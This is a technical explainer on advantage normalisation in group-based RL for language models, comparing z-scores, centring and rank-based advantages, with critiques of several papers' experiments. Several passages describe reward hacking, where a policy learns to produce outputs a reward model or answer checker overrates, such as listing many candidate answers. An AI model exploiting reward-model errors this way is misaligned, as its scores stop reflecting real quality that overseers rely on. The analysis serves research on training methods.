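Suppose each reward is $r_i = f_i + e_i$, where $f_i$ is the response's true quality and $e_i$ is an error with variance $\tau^2$ that is unrelated to quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use this model to argue that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. In a large group, the variance of the rewards is about $\sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}(f) + \tau^2$, and the share of it that is real is

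$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{\operatorname{Var}(f) + \tau^2}.$$

The z-score then splits into two parts:

$$\hat A_i = \underbrace{\frac{f_i - \bar f}{\sigma}}_{\text{standard deviation } \sqrt{R}} + \underbrace{\frac{e_i - \bar e}{\sigma}}_{\text{standard deviation } \sqrt{1-R}}.$$

The squares of the two standard deviations always add up to 1, so a noisier group gets advantages of the usual size that contain less signal.

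Suppose a reward model with $\tau = 0.05$ scores responses to two prompts. The responses to an essay prompt range from poor to excellent, and their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5. The responses to a summary prompt are about equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| | Essay prompt | Summary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the rewards | 0.502 | 0.051 |
| Real share of the variance, $R$ | 0.99 | 0.04 |
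| Signal and noise in the z-scores | 0.995 and 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.98 |
| Signal and noise after centring only | 0.50 and 0.05 | 0.01 and 0.05 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives both prompts advantages with a standard deviation of 1, even though the summary prompt's advantages are almost pure noise. With centring alone, the summary prompt's advantages are about a tenth the size of the essay prompt's. In a batch with equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt, noise accounts for 2% of the squared advantages after centring alone and 49% after the division.

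The division scales each prompt's signal and noise by the same factor, so it doesn't make any single prompt's update noisier. The harm comes from adding the prompts' updates together. If every prompt in the batch were like the summary prompt, centring alone would produce smaller but equally noisy updates, and an adaptive optimizer would enlarge them again.

A bound from *RAGEN-2*, which studies agents trained over several turns, describes how centring protects the batch. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a prompt's update satisfies

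$$\Big\|\frac1G\sum_i \hat A_i s_i\Big\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac1G\sum_i \hat A_i^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_i \|s_i\|^2}.$$

For centred advantages, the first factor on the right is the group's standard deviation, so a prompt whose rewards barely differ can't produce a large update. For z-scores that factor is always 1, so even a prompt whose rewards barely differ can produce a large update.

Centring rewards without filtering out low-variance prompts has a drawback if the loss also contains a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. RAGEN-2 sorted prompts into six bins by reward variance and found that the gradient from the rewards grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms was about the same in all six. The KL and entropy terms therefore dominate the small updates on low-variance prompts. RAGEN-2 argues that these terms push the model towards reasoning that is fluent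 and varied but hardly depends on the prompt.

### Errors that don't average out

Random noise slows learning but doesn't misdirect it. Apart from the constant $(G-1)/G$, the expected update with centred rewards is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[f] + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[e].$$

If the error is drawn anew each time, independently of the response, its mean doesn't depend on the policy and the last term is zero. But most reward models give the same text the same score every time. Their errors depend on features of the response, such as overrating long lists or confident phrasing, and a policy can learn to produce whatever the model overrates. The last term then steadily pushes the policy towards overrated responses, which is how reward hacking begins.

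Dividing by $\sigma$ strengthens this push where real differences are small. On the summary prompt, the z-scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the reward model's errors. As the policy learns to answer well during training, the responses in a group can become more alike in true quality, which lowers $R$ and makes error a growing part of each z-score. Centring alone leaves the push at its original, weaker strength but does not remove it.

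When a language model acts as the judge, part of the error is random and can be measured. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, built a reward for writing and instruction following from three scores. A language model gives two of them, a score on a list of criteria specific to the prompt and an overall grade. The third comes from programs that check explicit requirements such as length limits. For 100 prompts with 16 fixed responses each, they scored every group ten times. A response's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time without the programs and 11.8% of the time with them.

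If these figures refer to pairs of scorings and the scores are roughly normal, about 83% of the variance is repeatable without the programs and 93% with them. These are upper limits on $R$, because a repeatable score can still be wrong. The reward ranked a response that met fewer explicit requirements above one that met more in 14.8% of cases without the programs and 3.1% with them. Weng and colleagues kept only groups whose responses differed in which requirements they met, and the random share of the variance would be larger in groups with more similar responses.

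### The "illusory advantage" in image generation

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes what may be the same process in a text-to-image model, FLUX.1-dev, trained with groups of eight images and z-score advantages. With HPSv2 as the reward model, scores kept rising, but the images became badly over-saturated from around step 160. With UnifiedReward as the reward model, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

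They argue that reward models give similar images nearly identical scores, so dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns trivial gaps into large advantages, which they call illusory. Training then fits the policy to small quirks of the reward model. Their training setup makes close scores more likely because all eight images in a group start from the same random noise.

Dividing by $\sigma$ gives a group of near-identical images about as much weight as any other group, which is far more than its scores justify. Wang and colleagues overstate this effect when they conclude that the gradient's size is proportional to $1/\sigma$. That would be true if the rewards' distances from the mean stayed fixed as $\sigma$ shrank, but those distances shrink with it.

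The evidence is consistent with this weaker version but doesn't test it. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, and images from the policy trained with HPSv2 deteriorated sooner. But the two reward models may also differ in other ways, such as how easily a policy can exploit them. No run removed only the division by the standard deviation. The proposed remedy replaces scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons but still divides by the standard deviation, so its success can't show that the division caused the problem.

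The deterioration is also hard to quantify. After training on HPSv2, the images met 58.8% of prompt requirements, down from 61.3%, but they scored slightly higher on all three automatic quality measures not used in training. The evidence for a collapse in image quality therefore comes mainly from looking at the images.

Wang and colleagues also point out that shrinking or clipping the advantages would only weaken the push towards unreliable score increases. The equation for the expected update supports this, because any positive weight on $r$ is also a positive weight on $e$. No choice of scale can therefore fix a reward model that consistently scores worse responses above better ones.

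### Removing the division in open-ended tasks

The most direct test comes from Li and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight responses per prompt and scores from a learned reward model, Athene-RM-8B. They tried three rewards: the quality score alone, and the quality score multiplied by either of two measures of how much a response differs from the rest of its group. One counts word sequences that appear nowhere else in the group, and the other uses a classifier that judges whether two responses mean the same thing. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' responses with reference responses:

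| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate, with → without division | Arena-Hard creative writing, with → without division |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% |
| Quality × word-sequence diversity | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% |
| Quality × diversity of meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% |

Removing the division helped in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the score fell by 0.9 points on a benchmark whose confidence intervals extend about 3 to 4 points either way. Those intervals cover only the uncertainty of evaluating a finished model, and the table gives a single result for each setting, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. The best reason to believe the effect is real is the consistency of the three AlpacaEval gains, which all lie between 3.5 and 5.3 points.

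It is less clear whether noise is the cause, because Li and colleagues did not measure the reward model's error. Removing the division also changed the overall size of the advantages, and therefore the relative strength of the KL penalty in the loss. A run with batch-level scaling would have kept the overall size of the advantages steady while still giving low-variance groups less weight.

Weng and colleagues roughly controlled for the overall size of the advantages by comparing z-scores with centred rewards multiplied by 6, which is equivalent to dividing every group's centred rewards by a standard deviation of 1/6. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 give the best response a z-score of 1.22, and so do rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. With the fixed factor, the best response gets 3 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

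The two versions performed similarly at first, but the one with the fixed factor later improved faster and peaked higher, both in training reward and on IFEval, a test of whether responses follow explicit instructions. The IFEval result is more useful because a policy can also raise its training reward by exploiting the judge's errors. The comparison used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and a weaker judge than the main experiments. Weng and colleagues show only smoothed curves and call the comparison a diagnostic. All their main runs omit the division, so the improvements in those runs are not evidence for or against omitting it.

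### Errors in 0/1 rewards

A program that checks answers can also be wrong, but its errors have a different effect. Suppose it accepts a wrong response with probability $a$ and rejects a correct one with probability $b$. The observed success rate is then

$$q = a + (1-a-b)\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla q = (1-a-b)\,\nabla p.$$

If the errors are random, the average update still points in the right direction, but its length is multiplied by $1-a-b$. The added noise affects hard prompts most. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.1$, about 95% of accepted responses are correct when $p = 0.5$, but only 15% when $p = 0.01$. Over the same change in $p$, the share of the reward variance that reflects real correctness falls from 72% to 13%. On a prompt that the model can never solve, 34% of groups of eight still contain both accepted and rejected responses, and the updates from those groups are only noise.

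The division can't amplify this noise nearly as much as it can amplify noise in learned rewards. In groups of eight, it changes the relative weights of mixed groups by at most a factor of 1.5, whereas it caused an almost tenfold increase in the summary prompt's weight relative to the essay prompt's.

This limit affects how to interpret a second experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards, again with eight responses per prompt. Average accuracy on four competition benchmarks was 23.4% with the division and 23.5% without it. The chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts was 53.4% in both cases. They attribute the null result to noise-free rewards. But groups of eight with 0/1 rewards allow so little reweighting that a similar result would be likely even with an unreliable checker.

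If the error rates are known, replacing $r$ with $(r-a)/(1-a-b)$ gives correct responses an average reward of 1 and wrong ones an average of 0. This correction has no effect on z-scores, because centring removes the shift by $a$ and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. When advantages are only centred, the correction matters only if error rates differ between prompts, and then it gives more weight to prompts with worse checkers. If a checker has $1-a-b = 0.5$, for example, the correction doubles the prompt's advantages, including their noise. Reducing noise would require giving such prompts less weight, but the model would then learn less from them.

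Neither adjustment helps with consistent errors. If a checker accepts any response that lists several candidate answers including the right one, the policy can learn to list candidates.

### Giving noisy groups less weight

The simplest remedy for noisy learned rewards is to skip the division by the group's standard deviation. The advantages then need another scale, either a fixed factor, such as the 6 that Weng and colleagues use, or the standard deviation of the whole batch. Both options preserve the relative weights that centring alone gives.

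With a floor on the standard deviation, the program divides by the larger of $\sigma$ and some minimum, so most groups' rewards are still divided by $\sigma$. If the floor is $k\tau$, the noise in any group's advantages has a standard deviation of at most $1/k$. With $\tau = 0.05$ and a floor of 0.2, the essay prompt keeps its z-scores and the summary prompt's advantages shrink to about a quarter of their size. The usual $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$ is far too small to serve as this floor.

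A program can also discard low-variance groups. This removes their KL and entropy terms along with their advantages, which deals with the problem that RAGEN-2 describes. The threshold is hard to choose because the standard deviation of eight rewards is a rough estimate. If the errors are normal with $\tau = 0.05$, a threshold of 0.08 removes about 99% of groups whose responses are equally good, but also about three quarters of groups in which half the variance comes from real differences in quality.

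RAGEN-2's filter ranks the prompts in a batch by reward variance instead of applying a fixed threshold. It keeps prompts from the top down until they account for a chosen share of the total variance, such as 90%. In a batch with one essay prompt and one summary prompt, it would keep only the essay prompt.

The remaining option is to weight each group by its estimated reliability. If some responses are scored twice, half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates $\tau^2$. Each group's estimated reliability is then $\hat R = 1 - \tau^2/\sigma^2$, or zero if that is negative, and the program multiplies the group's z-scores by $\hat R$. If quality and error are normally distributed, $R\,(r_i - \bar r)$ is the best estimate of how far a response's true quality lies from the group's average. Scoring twice with the same reward model reveals only random error, while scoring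 with two separately trained models would also reveal consistent errors that they don't share.

For an equal mix of the two example prompts, the remedies give:

| Method | Size of advantages, essay prompt | Size of advantages, summary prompt | Noise in the squared advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-score | 1 | 1 | 49% |
| Centring only | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.0% |
| z-score with a floor of 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 6.8% |
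| Discarding the summary prompt | 1 | 0 | 1.0% |
| z-score times $R$ | 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.1% |

RAGEN-2 tests discarding but none of the other filters and weights in this table that go beyond centring, and it mostly uses rewards from games and exact checkers rather than learned rewards. It trained Qwen2.5-3B on a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), navigation on slippery ice (FrozenLake), mathematics questions and an arithmetic game. Filtering changed GRPO's best success rates by +9.0, −3.0, +1.2 and +2.2 points, respectively. For Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the changes were −0.4, +0.6, +1.4 and +1.4. This fits the theory that low-variance groups do less harm without the division, but most of the contrast comes from Sokoban. Different tables in the paper give gains of 8.0, 10.7 and 16.0 points for what appears to be the same Sokoban comparison with PPO, so differences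 of a few points are weak evidence.

All of these remedies except reliability weighting with a separate $\tau$ for each prompt treat high variance as a sign of real differences, but $\sigma^2$ also rises with $\tau^2$. *RAGEN-2* made movement in FrozenLake more random and found that filtering helped at levels of randomness up to 50%, but its advantage disappeared at 80% and above. At those levels, the prompts with high reward variance may be the ones where luck affects the reward most.

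### When prompts have different reward scales

The best argument for keeping the division is that rewards can vary more on one prompt than on another for reasons unrelated to quality or noise. Suppose the reward on prompt $x$ is $c_x(f_i + e_i)$, where $c_x$ is a scale specific to the prompt. The scale multiplies signal and noise alike, so it cancels out of $R$ and the z-score, but not out of the centred advantage. If half the prompts have a scale of 10 and the other half a scale of 1, and they are otherwise alike, the first half accounts for 99% of the squared advantages after centring, and the second half contributes almost nothing to training.

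A Bradley–Terry reward model may not score all prompts on the same scale, although in theory it should. Its training data only weakly determines the gaps between scores, so the gaps may be too large on kinds of prompts for which that data included many easy comparisons.

The scale of a composite reward can differ between prompts because of how the reward is built. Weng and colleagues' reward averages the available scores, with equal weights at the start of training. On a prompt with a single checkable requirement, such as a word limit, meeting it adds 1/3 to the reward. On a prompt with no such requirement and twenty equally weighted criteria, meeting one more criterion adds 1/40. Without division by the group's standard deviation, missing the word limit therefore counts about 13 times as much as missing one criterion, though nothing in the method establishes that it is 13 times as bad.

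Whether to divide by the group's standard deviation or only centre the rewards depends on how the reward error varies between prompts. If the error is about equally large for every prompt, groups with a small standard deviation contain mostly noise, and centring alone is better. If the error grows in proportion to the standard deviation, all groups are about equally reliable, and dividing removes an arbitrary difference in scale. When both scale and reliability vary, multiplying the z-scores by a per-prompt estimate of $R$ accounts for both.

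A developer can check this before training by scoring the responses to a few hundred prompts twice, preferably with two reward models put on a common scale, and plotting each prompt's estimated error against the standard deviation of its rewards. A flat line favours centring, and a straight line through the origin favours the division. None of the experiments above includes this measurement, so they show that removing the division helped with particular reward models, but not that noise was the reason.

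## Advantages computed from ranks

A rank-based advantage depends only on the order of the rewards within a group. The argument for using ranks is that reward models trained on human comparisons order responses more reliably than they measure how much better one is than another. But the size of a reward gap also indicates how reliable the order is, and ranking discards that information.

### GOPO's rule

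Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), which Choi and colleagues proposed in February 2026, keeps GRPO's objective and replaces only its advantages. The best response in a group gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between. If $\rho_i$ is the rank of response $i$, with 1 for the best, then

$$\hat A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G-1}.$$

For group A, this gives:

| Reward | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
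|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-score | −0.72 | −0.57 | −0.43 | 1.72 |
| GOPO | −2 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |

The response with reward 1.4 has a negative z-score, but GOPO raises its probability because it ranks second of four. If the 4.4 reward is accurate, the policy can do far better than 1.4 on this prompt, and the z-score is closer to the true gradient, but the rank is more reliable if the reward model has overrated the 4.4 response.

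A response with rank $\rho_i$ beats $G - \rho_i$ of the others and loses to $\rho_i - 1$. Its wins minus its losses are therefore $G + 1 - 2\rho_i$, and the rule becomes

$$\hat A_i = \frac{2}{G-1}\,(\text{wins}_i - \text{losses}_i).$$

The leave-one-out advantage averages the differences $r_i - r_j$ over the other responses. GOPO averages only the signs of those differences and doubles the result.

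*Rank-GRPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to recommend films as an ordered list, and "rank" in its name means a position in that list. The method gives each position its own advantage, which is still a z-score and is not computed from the ranks of rewards.

### Climbing the win rate

Let $F(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ earns a higher reward than a fresh response from the current policy, counting a tie as half. The other $G-1$ responses in the group are fresh responses from that policy. Each of them adds a win with probability $F(y)$ and a loss otherwise, so on average

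$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid y] = \frac{2}{G-1}\,(G-1)\,\big(F(y) - (1 - F(y))\big) = 2\,(2F(y) - 1).$$

The group size cancels. As with the leave-one-out advantage, it affects only the noise and not what the update optimizes.

To see what that is, freeze a copy of the current policy and consider how often the policy being trained beats the copy. This win rate is $w(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[F(y)]$, where $F$ stays fixed because the copy does. Its gradient is $\mathbb{E}[F(y)\,s(y)]$, where $s(y)$ is the gradient of the response's log-probability. The constant in $2(2F-1)$ drops out, as any baseline does, so

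$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A\, s] = 4\,\nabla w.$$

At the start of each step the win rate is exactly one half, and the update moves in the direction that raises it fastest. Vojnovic and Yun found the same kind of objective for GRPO with groups of two, where z-scores also depend only on the order of the rewards. With ranks, the objective takes this form for groups of any size.

Raising the win rate is not the same as raising the average reward. In the earlier example of a policy that earns 0, 1 or 4, the average advantages are:

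| Reward | Probability | Reward minus expected reward | z-score, groups of four | GOPO with ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −1.1 | −0.71 | −1 |
| 1 | 30% | −0.1 | +0.31 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 20% | +2.9 | +1.30 | +1.6 |

A response with reward 1 is slightly worse than the policy's average but beats a newly sampled response 65% of the time, so GOPO raises its probability quite strongly. This reversal disappears in large groups with z-scores but remains with ranks, because the rank-based objective depends only on the order of the rewards. Replacing the reward of 4 with 400 would therefore not change the rank-based advantages.

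The copy is renewed at every batch, so the policy is always trained to beat its most recent version. With three or more possible rewards, no single score increases with all these updates. Suppose policy X always earns 3, policy Y earns 4 with probability 60% and otherwise 1, and policy Z earns 5 with probability 40% and otherwise 2. Then Y beats X 60% of the time, Z beats Y 64% of the time, and X beats Z 60% of the time. In principle, training could cycle through such policies. A policy that can set the probability of each response freely would not cycle, because the response with the highest reward always has the highest $F$, so its probability rises relative to all the others. Cycling is a risk only when the model can't improve one thing without making another worse.

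Ranks also bring back the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec found when they trained models with z-scores to predict probabilities. If all the responses in a group predict the same event, the highest prediction ranks first when the event happens and last when it doesn't. Its average advantage is $2p - 2(1-p) = 2(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the event's true probability. This pushes predictions towards the extremes, as z-scores do, but the formula is exact for ranks, while for z-scores it was only an approximation for predictions that lie close together.

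### Tied rewards

When two responses earn the same reward, neither beats the other, so counting only wins and losses needs no separate rule for ties. Such counting is equivalent to giving tied responses the average of the ranks they occupy, called their midrank.

With midranks and 0/1 rewards, ranking changes nothing. Suppose $k$ of $G$ responses are correct. A correct response beats the $G-k$ wrong ones and ties with the rest, and a wrong response loses to the $k$ correct ones. Dividing wins minus losses by $G-1$ gives

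$$\frac{G-k}{G-1} \text{ for a correct response}, \qquad -\frac{k}{G-1} \text{ for a wrong one}.$$

These are the leave-one-out advantages, and GOPO's would be twice as large. In group B with one correct response, GOPO would give the correct response an advantage of 2 and each wrong one −0.29. GOPO with midranks would therefore maximize the average success rate and weight all prompts equally, regardless of difficulty.

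Choi and colleagues don't specify how to handle ties. Their formula gives each response a different rank from 1 to $G$, and a program that simply sorts the rewards would also do this, ordering tied responses arbitrarily. In group B with one correct response, the seven wrong ones would then get advantages from 1.43 down to −2. If the order is random, each wrong response still gets −0.29 on average, so the update remains correct on average, but two thirds of the group's squared advantages would be noise. With four correct responses, noise would make up 24% of the total. In a unanimous group, the advantages would be entirely noise, ranging from −2 to +2.

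Breaking ties by list position can also introduce bias, because the order may not be random. If a program lists responses in the order they finish, the short ones come first, and this tie-breaking rule would systematically favour or penalize them.

Exact ties are rare with the reward models that GOPO was designed for, but common when a language model grades responses on a coarse scale. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng et al., 2026), a paper on machine translation, found that judges scoring translations one at a time often give several of them the same top score. Midranks give these translations the same rank, while sorting gives them different ranks despite their equal scores.

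### Near ties and outliers

If the reward gaps in group A shrank by a factor of 1,000, GOPO's advantages would still be −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2. Even when rewards differ only by noise, GOPO ranks them and spreads the advantages over the same full range. Ranks therefore amplify noise in groups whose responses are nearly equal, as z-scores do.

Ranks are slightly worse than z-scores when rewards are normally distributed. In large groups of such rewards, the correlation between a reward and its rank is $\sqrt{3/\pi} \approx 0.98$, so ranking lowers the correlation with true quality by about 2%. The correlation falls from 0.995 with z-scores to 0.97 with ranks for the essay prompt, where the reward differences are mostly real, and from 0.20 to 0.19 for the summary prompt, where they are mostly error.

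Under the Bradley–Terry model, small reward differences are unreliable, although Choi and colleagues present the amplification as a strength and write that GOPO enlarges "small but reliable ordinal differences". A judge would prefer the response with reward 1.4 to the one with 1.2 only 55% of the time, and the one with 4.4 to the one with 1.4 about 95% of the time. GOPO puts the same distance, 1.33, between the members of both pairs. The argument for ranks is that a reward model can't distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 5, which may well be true, but the model could still distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 0.2.

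A program could keep some of that information by treating two rewards as tied if they differ by less than the reward model's typical error. With a threshold of 0.5, the first three responses in group A would each get −0.67 and the fourth would get 2. In the shrunken group, all four would get zero. None of the rank-based methods from 2025 and 2026 described here does this.

Ranks make advantages less sensitive to outliers. Raising the reward of 4.4 to 40.4 doesn't change any of GOPO's four advantages, but it makes the other three z-scores nearly equal. Ranks also limit the outlier's share of the update. The top response in group A accounts for 74% of the sum of squared advantages with z-scores and 45% with ranks. In a group of eight, its share could reach 88% with z-scores but at most 29% with untied ranks.

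When advantages are computed from ranks, the size of an extreme reward doesn't affect the other responses' advantages, but a response that the reward model wrongly ranks first still gets the largest advantage in its group.

### Ranks in evolution strategies

Evolution strategies already used ranks, partly to limit the influence of outliers. These methods optimize a parameter vector by trying many random variations of it and moving towards those with the best scores, or fitness. Wierstra and colleagues, who developed natural evolution strategies from 2008, replaced the fitness values with fixed weights that depend only on rank, and called this fitness shaping. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used fitness shaping to train policies for video games and simulated robots. They wanted to remove the influence of outliers and make the search less likely to settle early in a poor local optimum.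 Their program spaced the ranks evenly from −½ to ½, which is GOPO's rule divided by four.

Using ranks also makes the search insensitive to any change in the fitness function that preserves the order of its values. Optimizing a positive quantity, its logarithm or its cube produces exactly the same run, so settings that work on one problem are more likely to work on another.

In an evolution strategy, all the variations in a population are attempts at the same problem, so ranking them affects only their weight relative to each other. A training batch for a language model contains many prompts, and the responses to each prompt are ranked separately. Ranking therefore also affects the weight of each prompt relative to the others, because every group without ties gets advantages of the same size, whether its rewards differ a lot or hardly at all.

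### GOPO's experiments

Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each step used 128 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), open-ended chat (UltraChat) and following explicit instructions. Most runs used a Skywork reward model.

For the first two tasks, GPT-5 compared responses from the two policies on five criteria and chose the winner by majority. It did so at eight or ten points during training and at three sampling temperatures. Averaging the published figures over the temperatures gives these win rates for GOPO:

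| Model | TL;DR, all checkpoints | TL;DR, last checkpoint | UltraChat, all checkpoints | UltraChat, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 55% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 4B | 53% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| 8B | 57% | 56% | 53% | 57% |

The individual figures range from 46% to 62%, and 22 of the 168 are below 50%, so Choi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that GOPO's policy is guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops. Still, all the averages are above 50%, and on TL;DR the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models won at every checkpoint and temperature. The confidence intervals come from repeated sampling of the same trained policies, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

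The difference is clearer in the rewards, where GOPO's average stayed above GRPO's on both training and held-out prompts. On TL;DR, GOPO reached GRPO's best held-out reward after 100 of 200 steps with the largest model and 250 of 500 with the smallest. It did so on UltraChat after 125 of 200 steps with the largest model. On IFEval, the smallest model scored higher with GOPO and reached its best scores earlier.

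Choi and colleagues also compared those earlier GOPO checkpoints with GRPO's final policies, and GOPO won between 50% and 53% of the time. Responses from the two methods were therefore about equally good at the same reward, which is evidence that GOPO learns faster but not that it reaches a better final policy. On TL;DR with the 4-billion-parameter model, GOPO's win rate also fell from about 57% over the first three checkpoints to about 50% over the last three, although its lead with the largest model on UltraChat grew.

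### Better advantages or larger ones?

A simple reason for faster learning would be larger updates. The mean squared advantage in a group is 1 with z-scores, whatever the rewards are. With GOPO it is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G \hat A_i^2 = \frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

which is 2.22 for groups of four, 1.71 for groups of eight, and close to 4/3 for very large ones. Choi and colleagues derive this ratio themselves and prove that, under simplifying assumptions, it is also the ratio of the noise in the two methods' gradients. They offer it as part of the explanation for GOPO's faster convergence. But it comes from the choice of ±2 as the ends of the scale and has nothing to do with ranking. If the ends were ±1.53, the mean square in groups of eight would be 1.

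At a group size of eight, GOPO's advantages are $\sqrt{1.71} \approx 1.31$ times as large as GRPO's in root mean square. With plain gradient ascent, that is like raising the learning rate by 31%. Adam would cancel most of this increase, but the KL penalty would still be weaker, as if its coefficient were 24% lower. Choi and colleagues found that GOPO's policies moved away from the reference model faster than GRPO's did, which is consistent with this.

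Both methods used the same learning rate, and they were not compared in any experiment with advantages of equal size or at equal distance from the reference model. Training of the larger models stopped when GOPO's KL divergence reached a limit. The limit applied only to GOPO, and the GRPO policy had drifted less by the same step.

Making each step 31% longer would cut the number of steps by about 24% if everything else stayed the same, which is less than the 38% to 50% that GOPO saved in the runs above. The weaker penalty and a real benefit of ranks could each account for some of the rest. The experiments can't separate these two effects, but dividing GOPO's advantages by 1.31 and tuning the learning rate separately for each method would.

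Choi and colleagues also argue that GOPO is safer in large groups. Assuming that no response's gradient is longer than some constant $C$, they prove that GOPO's update has length at most $2C$, while their bound for GRPO grows with $\sqrt{\log G}$. The GRPO bound grows because the proof multiplies every gradient by the largest advantage in its group. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound used in *RAGEN-2* instead limits an update's length to $C$ times the root mean square of the advantages. GRPO's limit is then $C$ at every group size, which is lower than GOPO's limit of $1.31\,C$ for groups of eight.

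### Z-scores of ranks

Several other methods from 2026 convert a ranking of responses into rewards, which GRPO then standardizes. Without ties, the ranks in a group of $G$ always have the same standard deviation, so dividing by it rescales all groups equally. The result is GOPO's rule with different end points. In groups of eight, the best response gets an advantage of +1.53 and the worst gets −1.53.

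When rewards are 0 or 1 and tied responses each get the average of the ranks they span (the midrank), the ranks in a group are a linear function of the rewards. Their z-scores are therefore identical to GRPO's advantages, including the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts.

Because standardized ranks have the same overall size as standardized scores, comparing them avoids the main confounder in GOPO's experiments. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, made such a comparison with a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters on writing tasks. They trained it with scores from two reward models, and then with ranks from the same two models. On WritingBench, where the model had scored 70.9 out of 100 before reinforcement learning, the results were:

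| Reward model | Scores | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| URM, 8B | 73.1 | 74.7 |

If both versions used GRPO's usual division, this is the closest thing to a direct test of ranks against z-scores. Ranks did better with both reward models, by 0.8 and 1.6 points. The paper does not report how much results varied across training runs, so these gaps could be partly due to chance.

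A third reward model, which Niu and colleagues trained to rank several responses at once, raised the score to 81.3. That gain is much larger than the gain from either switch from scores to ranks, but it comes from a different reward model with different training data.

Their theoretical argument for ranks is weaker than this evidence. They point out that a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4, whereas a reward model's scores have no such limit. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation afterwards, so the advantages have a variance of 1 in both cases. Ranks instead change how that variance is distributed within the group, as the outlier in group A shows.

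### Ranks that carry no information

Niu and colleagues also used ranks to get a training signal from groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. Their hybrid reward adds a small bonus to the 0/1 reward:

$$r_i = r_i^{0/1} + 0.1\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{G}{\rho_i} - 1\Big).$$

The bonus varies least among the top ranks, although they describe it as favouring the top-ranked responses. In a group of eight, the best response gets a bonus of 0.1000 and the second best gets 0.0995, while neighbouring ranks in the bottom half differ by 0.01 to 0.02. Correct responses always rank above wrong ones, and among correct responses, shorter ones rank higher. A final rule stops a correct response's advantage from falling below −0.001 and a wrong one's from rising above 0.001.

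On eight mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 55.4%, compared with 53.4% for GRPO, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model to 65.9%, compared with 62.9%. To find out how much the ranking contributed, Niu and colleagues replaced it with a random order that still put correct responses first. The averages over four benchmarks in this smaller experiment were:

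| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 36.3% |
| Random order, correct responses first | 37.5% |
| Order from the ranking model | 38.0% |

Random ranks produced 1.2 points of the 1.7-point gain. Niu and colleagues attribute this to the strict priority of correct responses, but GRPO already gives correct responses higher advantages than wrong ones, so that priority adds nothing new in groups that contain both.

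The limits on the advantages are a more likely explanation, if the random version kept them. In a group of eight correct responses in random order, half get positive advantages, and the limit removes nearly all of the negative ones. If the program divides by the standard deviation, each response gets about +0.45 on average, whatever it contains, and the expected update raises the success rate. A group of eight wrong responses also raises it, by making wrong answers less likely. Unanimous groups therefore start to contribute, and they would do so without any ranking if every correct response got a small positive advantage.

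A test with different group sizes partly fits this. The method's lead over GRPO was 1.0 point with groups of eight and zero with groups of sixteen, which are less often unanimous. With groups of four, which are unanimous most often, the lead was only 0.4 points, so chance or some other factor also affected the results.

### Ranks from judges that compare

A judge that sees several responses together can order them without first scoring each one. Yang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro put 56% of translation pairs in the right order on average when it scored translations one at a time, and 70% when it saw the whole group. On a set of idioms and slang, accuracy rose from 51% to 89%. Some of the improvement comes from breaking ties rather than correcting wrong orders, because giving two translations the same score counts as a mistake whenever one is better. Their own reward model compares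 the translations in a group but then outputs scores, which GRPO standardizes in the usual way, so the gain from comparing translations doesn't require discarding the distances between their scores.

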